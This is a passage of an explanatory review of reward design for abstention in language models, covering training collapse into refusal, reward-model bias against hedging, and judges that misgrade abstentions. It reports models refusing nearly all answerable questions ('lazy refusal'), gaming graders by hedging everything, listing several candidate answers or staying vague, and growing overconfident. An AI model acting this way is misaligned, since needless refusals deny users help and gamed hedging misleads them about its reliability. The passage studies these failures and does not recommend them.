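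Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, tried a reward of 0.05 for abstaining when training Qwen2.5 7B to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. Without the reward, the model got 49% of questions right and refused 2%. With it, the model refused 99.9% and got none right. They attribute this to "lazy refusal", since refusing takes less work than a search with several steps. They also used GRPO, so normalization probably contributed. When the model had first learned to imitate 5,000 successful searches by a stronger model, even a reward of 0.2 led it to refuse only 24% of questions. A model that is already fairly good at a task produces fewer groups without a right answer.

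The obvious correction is to subtract the average without dividing by the standard deviation, as *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* proposes. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) reports that this change brought an average improvement of 0.06 in its measure of how faithfully Llama 3.1 8B expressed uncertainty. The change isn't a complete solution, because *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* also left out the division and its reinforcement learning still brought no consistent gains.

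### Collapse without normalization

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, prove that a model can stop answering even if the update doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Their proof covers a simplified model and requires three conditions:

- Answering every question loses points on average.
- Decisions about different questions depend on a shared signal with a limited range, so learning to decline hard questions also makes the model decline easy ones.
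- Abstaining is an action that the model can choose during training.

Suppose the penalty is 4.5, which sets the threshold at 82%. Hard questions make up 80% of the training set, and the model gets 25% of them right. The rest are easy, and it gets 95% of those right. An answer to a hard question loses 3.1 points on average, while an answer to an easy one gains 0.7, so the best policy is to answer only the easy questions. But answering everything loses about 2.4 points per question, so the model can reduce its losses quickly by answering both kinds less often.

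Developers commonly add a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from its starting point, and might expect it to stop this drift. Let A be the probability that the model answers a question and v the internal score that determines A. Training changes v in proportion to

A(1 − A) × [m − β(v − v₀)]

where m is the average number of points gained by answering, v₀ is the starting score and β is the strength of the KL penalty. The factor A(1 − A) multiplies both the effect of the reward and the pull back toward the starting point. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand tries. A model that almost never answers therefore hardly changes, even on questions where answering would gain points.

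During such a collapse, the average reward starts below zero and rises toward it, with the gap roughly halving each time the length of training doubles. A developer who watched only the reward would see steady improvement while the model answered fewer and fewer questions.

Che and colleagues reproduced the collapse in Qwen2.5 1.5B with a mix of hard and easy trivia questions. They restricted the model's first token to "answer" or "refuse" so they could read the probability of answering directly. On 500 easy questions outside the training set, the median probability fell from 100% to below 1% within ten training steps in all three runs. When the researchers forced the model to answer those questions, it still got 94% to 97% right. The median stayed at 100% in a control version without the reward signal from the hard questions, which shows that this signal had caused the model to stop answering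 easy ones.

A single run with the larger Qwen2.5 7B also collapsed within ten steps. It answered almost no questions for about 6,000 steps before it began to answer again, so a collapse is not always permanent, but waiting for a recovery could take a lot of compute.

Dividing by the standard deviation causes a different error once most responses are abstentions. In a group with one answer and seven abstentions, a right answer has an advantage of +2.65 and a wrong one −2.65, whatever the penalty. The update then favors answering whenever the model is right more than half the time. With a penalty of 4.5, it would encourage answers that are right 60% of the time, even though they lose 1.2 points on average. Normalization can therefore make a model answer too rarely early in training and too often later.

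The first condition helps explain why Jha and colleagues' Granite model, which was right only about half the time, stopped answering altogether at a threshold of 65%. Their Qwen3 model also met the condition at that threshold but still answered most questions, so meeting it does not guarantee that a model will stop answering. Wei and colleagues' Llama model, which was given documents to read, was right more often than wrong even before training, so at their penalty of 1, abstaining on everything would have done little to raise its reward.

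Che and colleagues built their question mixtures to satisfy the first condition, and both of their models are from the Qwen2.5 family. They did not test refusals that a model writes in its own words, without a fixed point for choosing whether to answer.

### Keeping abstention out of training

Their fix is to reward accurate confidence, as Damani and colleagues do, and to apply the threshold only after training. The model must then answer every question during training, so it keeps practicing.

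The reward again combines points for correctness with the Brier score, but the correctness term needs more weight. If confidence is accurate and a correct answer earns w points, the average reward is

wp − p(1 − p) = (w − 1)p + p²

Damani and colleagues used w = 1, which gives an always-wrong model almost no reward for improving. Raising its accuracy from 0 to 1% would earn 0.0001 points. With w = 2, the same improvement would earn 0.0101, about a hundred times as much.

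Che and colleagues used w = 2 and the same question mixture that had caused the collapse. The 1.5B model's coverage rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy from 43% to 69%. The 7B model reached 98% coverage and 94% accuracy in its single run. The researchers trained a small additional component to read each model's confidence from its internal state, so their results don't show that confidence stated in words would work as well.

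### Rewards that depend on what the model knows

Three other methods keep abstention in training but adjust its reward, or its effect on the update, question by question.

Gao and colleagues use the eight sampled responses to judge whether the model knows an answer. If at least one is right, right answers earn 1 and both errors and abstentions earn −1. If none is right, abstentions earn 1 and errors earn −1. In the first half of training, a random half of the questions use a plain reward for correctness instead. Errors and abstentions both earn zero under the plain reward, so a group of responses with no right answer has no effect on training. In the second half, every question uses the adjusted reward.

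| Model and training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, none | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | −16.6 |
| Llama, correctness only | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% | 12.6 |
| Llama, ternary reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 23.4 |
| Llama, KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 26.0 |
| Qwen2.5, none | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% | −21.5 |
| Qwen2.5, correctness only | 37.0% | 63.0% | 0% | −26.0 |
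| Qwen2.5, ternary reward | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% | 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5, KARL | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% | 2.1 |

KARL recovered many right answers that the ternary reward had suppressed, but it also produced more errors. On these questions it scores higher than the ternary reward only if the penalty for an error is below 1.5 points for Llama or 0.75 for Qwen2.5. KARL did better on biomedical questions, which were not part of the training. Llama got 58% of them right and 10% wrong with KARL, against 39% and 4% with the ternary reward, so KARL scores higher there for penalties up to about 3.4 points.

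The method's main weakness is that one lucky answer makes a question count as known. A question that the model gets right on 10% of attempts will count as known in 57% of groups of eight attempts, and the reward then penalizes abstaining on it. A developer can't correct this by changing the points, because each group has only two reward values and normalization cancels the gap between them. The training questions also matter. When Gao and colleagues trained Llama on questions that it already got right about 90% of the time, it abstained on only 0.5% of test questions and got 51% wrong.

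In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) keep the ternary reward but add 1 − 2s to the abstention's advantage after normalization, where s is the share of attempted answers in the group that are right. With five right answers, two wrong ones and an abstention, the abstention's advantage falls from −0.44 to −0.87. Adjusting the reward itself also changes the advantages of right and wrong answers, and when they tried that, accuracy fell by 0.8 percentage points.

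This adjustment does not remove the cause of the abstention trap. With two abstentions and six errors, it raises each abstention's advantage from 1.73 to 2.73, so the update favors abstaining even more. Pan and colleagues report no collapse at full strength, but they trained for only 20 steps. Their method identified when to abstain better than the plain ternary reward on only 17 of 31 test sets, and they ran each version once. On one set of questions about current facts, accuracy fell from 54% to 37% at 30% strength but was 56% at 50% strength. They conclude that a weak adjustment destabilizes training, but random variation between runs seems at least as likely, and it could also explain the small gains.

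Zhang and colleagues estimate the model's success rate on each training question in advance. Their method, AWA-RL, gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 1 − p^γ for an abstention, where p is the estimated success rate and γ is what they call the "courage" factor. For a question with a 40% success rate, the abstention reward is 0.60 when γ is 1 and 0.17 when γ is 0.2. In theory, γ sets the threshold above which answering earns more on average than abstaining. The threshold is a 50% success rate when γ is 1 and about 25% when γ is 0.2.

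The training program also compares the model's refusal rate with the rate that the estimates predict. If the model refuses too often, the program lowers the abstention reward, even below zero if necessary. This can stop a collapse despite normalization, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of a reward gap but not its direction. Once an abstention earns less than an error, the update makes the model more likely to try to answer.

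| Training | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, no abstention reward | 49% | 49% | 2% |
| From scratch, fixed reward of 0.05 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| From scratch, AWA-RL with γ = 0.2 | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| After imitation, no abstention reward | 55% | 44% | 1% |
| After imitation, fixed reward of 0.2 | 49% | 27% | 24% |
| After imitation, AWA-RL with γ = 0.2 | 53% | 28% | 19% |

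AWA-RL prevented the collapse when training started from scratch. When training started after imitation, it produced four more right answers per hundred questions than the fixed reward, with almost the same number of errors. The advantage was smaller at more cautious settings. The method requires an extra pass through the training questions, and developers have to tune γ for each model and dataset. Zhang and colleagues warn that it may encourage refusals on topics that models know poorly, such as minority cultures.

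The estimates also go out of date as the model improves. If training teaches it to answer more questions, it will refuse less often than the original estimates predict, so the program will raise the reward for refusing.

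## How graders and learned reward models treat doubt

A grader must classify each reply as right, wrong or an abstention before a scoring rule can penalize errors or reward abstention. For open-ended questions, the grader is usually a judge, a language model that compares each reply with a reference answer. The judge has to classify replies such as "I'm not sure, but I think it's Harrisburg", "a city on the Susquehanna" and "Which state do you mean?" A reward model gives each reply a single score without classifying it, so any reward or penalty for expressing doubt is part of that score.

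Some developers avoid the problem by requiring a fixed answer format. In an experiment in *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a small model had to end each arithmetic solution with a number or "I don't know", and a reply that the grading program couldn't read lost as many points as a wrong one. A fixed format works for arithmetic, but chatbot users expect ordinary sentences.

### The threshold implied by a reward model

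Suppose a reward model gives an average score of C to right answers to a question, A to abstentions and E to errors. As on an exam, answering pays when the probability of being right, p, is above

t = (A − E)/(C − E)

An examiner chooses the three numbers, but a reward model learns them, and its developer may never have worked out the threshold they imply.

Kalai and colleagues point out that WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, may score "I don't know" below a reply with factual errors. Suppose an abstention scores 4 on its 10-point scale, a wrong answer 5 and a right answer 9. Guessing then has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the chance of being right is above (4 − 5)/(9 − 5), or −25%, which is always the case. A model with a 10% chance of being right expects 5.4 points from a guess, and even one that is certain to be wrong gets 5. With the same scores for right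 and wrong answers, "I don't know" would have to score 8 for guessing to be better only when the chance of being right is above 75%.

WildBench's scale can also be read more strictly. A judge who gave a completely false reply only 3 points would raise the threshold to 1/6, or about 17%. Two judges could therefore both follow the instructions and disagree about whether a hopeless guess should score higher than an admission of ignorance.

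Written exams can create the same incentive. If a marker gives 2 points out of 10 for a fluent but wrong essay and none for a blank page, the threshold is again −25%, so a student should write something however little they know.

OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. This ranking keeps the threshold between 0% and 100% but doesn't determine where it falls:

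| Right answer | "I don't know" | Wrong answer | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −1 | 0 | −10% (always guess) |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 10% |
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 9 | 0 | 90% |

The last three rows all satisfy OpenAI's ranking.

Developers usually turn raters' choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the difference between two replies' scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers the first to the second. If raters prefer right answers to wrong ones 90% of the time, the odds are 9 to 1 and the scores differ by 2.20. If they prefer "I don't know" to a wrong answer 60% of the time, those scores differ by 0.41. Answering then earns a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the chance of being right exceeds 0.41/2.20, or about 18%. This threshold depends on how consistently raters choose one reply over another, which may have little to do with how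 much harm an error does. If raters were evenly split between "I don't know" and a wrong answer, the threshold would be zero, as under number-right scoring.

*DB3 Team's Solution For Meta KDD Cup' 25* (2025) describes a contest entry whose training pairs ranked right answers above "I don't know" on answerable questions, and "I don't know" above false answers on unanswerable ones. With these pairs, the confidence threshold for answering depends on which questions the team counted as answerable, which it decided by checking whether its system got them right. The team also used reinforcement learning with rewards of k for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for an error. These rewards set the threshold directly at 1/(1 + k), which is 50% when k is 1 and 25% when k is 3.

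### Reward models and hedged answers

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested how five reward models score answers that express doubt. They took right and wrong answers to questions from four collections, covering mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and began some of them with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". In their view, a reward model that can do the task should rank an unhedged right answer highest, followed by a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and an unhedged wrong answer.

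The table averages their results over the four collections:

| Reward model | Prefers a hedged wrong answer to a flat wrong one | Prefers a hedged right answer to a flat wrong one | Accuracy lost when the right answer is hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 5% | 46% | 27 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 13% | 53% | 23 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 5% | 28% | 31 points |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 26% | 52% | 23 points |
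| DeBERTa (older) | 34% | 40% | 9 points |

All five models usually scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated without hedging, and hedging a right answer lowered their accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. Skywork-Llama-8B, which led a public ranking of reward models at the time, chose right answers over wrong ones about 73% of the time, but only 46% when the right answer was hedged. The four newer models mostly preferred unhedged wording even on questions where they had ranked a wrong answer above the right one, so the preference depended little on whether they could recognize the right answer.

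The bias was fairly easy to reduce. Fein and colleagues compared each reward model's internal activity on hedged and unhedged versions of the same answers, then removed the component that distinguished them. The average penalty for hedging a right answer fell to about zero, and accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%. But they did not test a bare "I don't know", so their results do not give the threshold for abstaining.

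Earlier studies found a similar bias. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) reported that reward models favored responses that stated high confidence, regardless of their quality. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review, cites work in which plain statements received higher rewards than emphatic ones, while statements expressing doubt received negative rewards. A developer could also discourage hedging by accident. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues, without testing this claim directly, that penalizing long replies removes hedges along with other words.

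*Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found the opposite pattern in a collection of replies about images that GPT-4V, an OpenAI model, had rated. Among pairs of similar length, the preferred replies contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones. The most common were words like "suggests" and "likely", which are normal in descriptions of pictures and which a judge may not treat as admissions of ignorance. So a developer can't assume that every reward model penalizes every kind of hedge.

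### Confidence after preference training

Models tend to become more confident after training on preferences. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon compared four families of open models before and after this training, using 500 multiple-choice questions. The gap between the models' confidence and their accuracy grew by an average of 9.3 percentage points, while accuracy hardly changed. Rescaling the probabilities removed most of the difference, which suggests that the models had become more confident overall without getting worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

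Training stages other than preference training also make confident errors more common. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tracked these errors through successive stages of training, controlling for length. Their rate roughly quadrupled, from 0.28% to 1.16%, when the model learned to imitate example answers, then rose to 2.79% after preference training and 3.83% after reinforcement learning with checkable answers.

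Preference training can lead a model to flag fewer of its own errors even when the preferences don't reflect a taste for confident prose. In *Forward versus Backward* (2026), the preferred responses in the training pairs were those marked correct. The original model flagged 67.8% of its own errors when it checked its work, but the trained versions flagged about 45%.

### Human raters and LLM judges

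*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) compared people and language models as graders. The researchers took 2,000 answers that people had marked right or wrong and used GPT-4o to add expressions of certainty or doubt without changing the content. Llama-3-8B accepted 95.0% of one set of right answers in their plain form, but only 47.8% when they expressed doubt. The larger Llama-3-70B's acceptance rate fell less, from 94.8% to 91.8%. Human judges graded the content and showed no such bias.

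Those people were checking answers against a key, but raters who choose the reply they like better may behave differently. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that factual errors had little effect on people's overall scores. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that raters often disagreed about refusals, including those based on what the model could do. Neither result proves that people prefer confidence as such, but raters who overlook errors and disagree about refusals will bring the two scores closer together, which lowers the threshold in the Bradley-Terry calculation.

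### Abstentions that graders miss

A grader that mistakes abstentions for errors also lowers the threshold. If it does this to a share m of abstentions, the average score for abstaining falls from A to (1 − m)A + mE, and the threshold falls from t to (1 − m)t. A developer who intends a threshold of 75% but uses a judge that marks one abstention in five as an error is training for a threshold of 60%.

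Judges vary considerably in accuracy. Moon's main judge matched carefully checked labels on 97.1% of 240 replies, and a second language model matched them on 95.4%. A simple program that searched the first sentence for phrases like "I don't know" matched only 83.8%, because many replies avoid answering without saying so. For one model, the main judge counted 20% of replies as abstentions, while the program counted 1%.

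The judge in *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of whether models decline unanswerable questions, was 88% accurate on a hand-labeled sample. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), the judge's label matched the human's on 84 of 100 replies. In 10 of the 16 mismatches, the judge labeled the reply an abstention and the human did not. If the reply was actually a wrong answer, this mistake also lowers the threshold for answering, because the model escapes the penalty.

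Human graders can also mistake abstentions for wrong answers. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open models 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and a version missing a key detail. "Of which tribe was Geronimo a chief?", for example, lost Geronimo's name. The sensible reply to the incomplete version is to ask who is meant. Two of the researchers graded the replies and agreed 92.5% of the time on whether they were right, but both had been marking requests for clarification as wrong answers, contrary to their own rules. A later check changed 247 labels to abstentions, including nearly every clarification or refusal in reply to the incomplete questions. High agreement between graders is weak evidence that they are grading correctly, since they may share the same mistake.

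Partial abstentions are even harder to grade. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether AI agents, which carry out tasks rather than just answer questions, hold back when they should. Its judge at first did not count an agent as abstaining if it refused a problematic step but completed the safe ones, so the researchers had to add this case to the judge's instructions.

### Partly right answers

*Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a judge's verdicts on replies to legal questions with human verdicts. The judge was stricter than people, rejecting 15% of the replies they considered correct but accepting only 3% of those they considered wrong. Some of the rejected replies were accurate but not specific enough. A model trained by such a judge would learn to add details, including ones it was unsure of.

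The judge in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) was told to accept a reply if any part contained the right information. This rule works for long-winded replies, but a model could exploit it by naming both Harrisburg and Philadelphia when asked for the capital of Pennsylvania. A grader can prevent this by requiring one final answer.

Vague answers are another way to avoid being wrong. One reply in the 2024 study of judges dated the link between jelly beans and Easter to "the early 20th century". The reference answer was the 1930s, and the human label was "correct". An answer that covers several decades is less likely to be wrong than one that names a single decade, so this grading rewards a model for being less precise than it could be. Asking for a specific level of precision ("in which decade?") removes most of this advantage.

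### Hedging everything

Fein and colleagues' ideal ranking, like OpenAI's, leaves a threshold open. Suppose a hedge lowers the score of a right answer by *a* and raises the score of a wrong one by *b*. Hedging then pays when

p < b/(a + b)

If hedging lowers the score of a right answer by 0.1 points and raises the score of a wrong one by 0.3, a model should hedge whenever it is less than 75% sure. If hedging doesn't lower the score of right answers, which the ranking allows, the model can hedge everything without losing points, and users would then learn nothing from the hedges.

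An evaluator can check whether a model hedges everything by comparing how often its hedged and unhedged answers are wrong. Sadi and colleagues made this comparison for models that had not been asked to express confidence. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, so the hedges were somewhat informative. But the models hedged too little, since 75.3% of their wrong answers had no hedge. Given one right and one wrong answer, a reader relying on the hedges would pick out the wrong one only 56% of the time, counting ties as half, where chance is 50%.

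The 75.3% depends on what counts as a hedge, and a broader definition would give a lower figure. Sadi and colleagues counted "I think" and "might" as hedges, but put "likely" in the same middle category as a plain statement. Their graders agreed only moderately on these categories at first, then agreed completely after rereading the definitions and grading again.

A grader could instead convert each hedge into a probability and apply a proper scoring rule. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) collected data for this by asking people to rate the confidence of hedged answers from 0 to 100. But people don't always read hedges alike. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), individual raters chose the same category of certainty as the majority 79% to 93% of the time, depending on the language. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty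 Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) found that models also use hedges inconsistently, attaching the same phrase to very different levels of internal confidence on different sets of questions. A fixed table that turned "probably" into 70% would therefore misjudge many answers, and asking the model for a number is simpler.

Another option is to reward hedges only when they are specific. The honesty instructions in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a method for producing preference data, group replies that pinpoint their own possible mistakes with replies that are correct and confident. They treat replies that express only vague doubt separately. A specific hedge such as "The treaty dates from 1648, though I'm unsure of the month" shows a reader what to check, unlike a general disclaimer at the end of every reply.

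### Needless refusals

A judge or reward model that scores refusals generously encourages models to refuse whenever a question looks difficult. AbstentionBench measures the share of unanswerable questions that a model declines, so a model that declined every question would score 100% on this measure. The benchmark therefore also needs its separate check of answers to the answerable questions.

*Stick to What You Know* (2026) mixes answerable questions with unanswerable ones, such as questions about invented concepts. It reports the share of unanswerable questions that a model refuses and the share of its refusals that fall on unanswerable questions. If half the questions are unanswerable, a model that refuses everything scores 100% on the first measure but only 50% on the second. However, a question about something that doesn't exist is unanswerable for everyone, so a model could learn to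 spot such questions without learning to detect gaps in its own knowledge.

*Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) tests models by asking ordinary factual questions twice, much as Waters did with his navy students. The model may refuse the first time, but the grader counts a second refusal as an error. If the model is meant to answer whenever it is at least 75% likely to be right, and it correctly answers 90% of the questions it first refused, its refusals lose it points and deprive its users of good answers.
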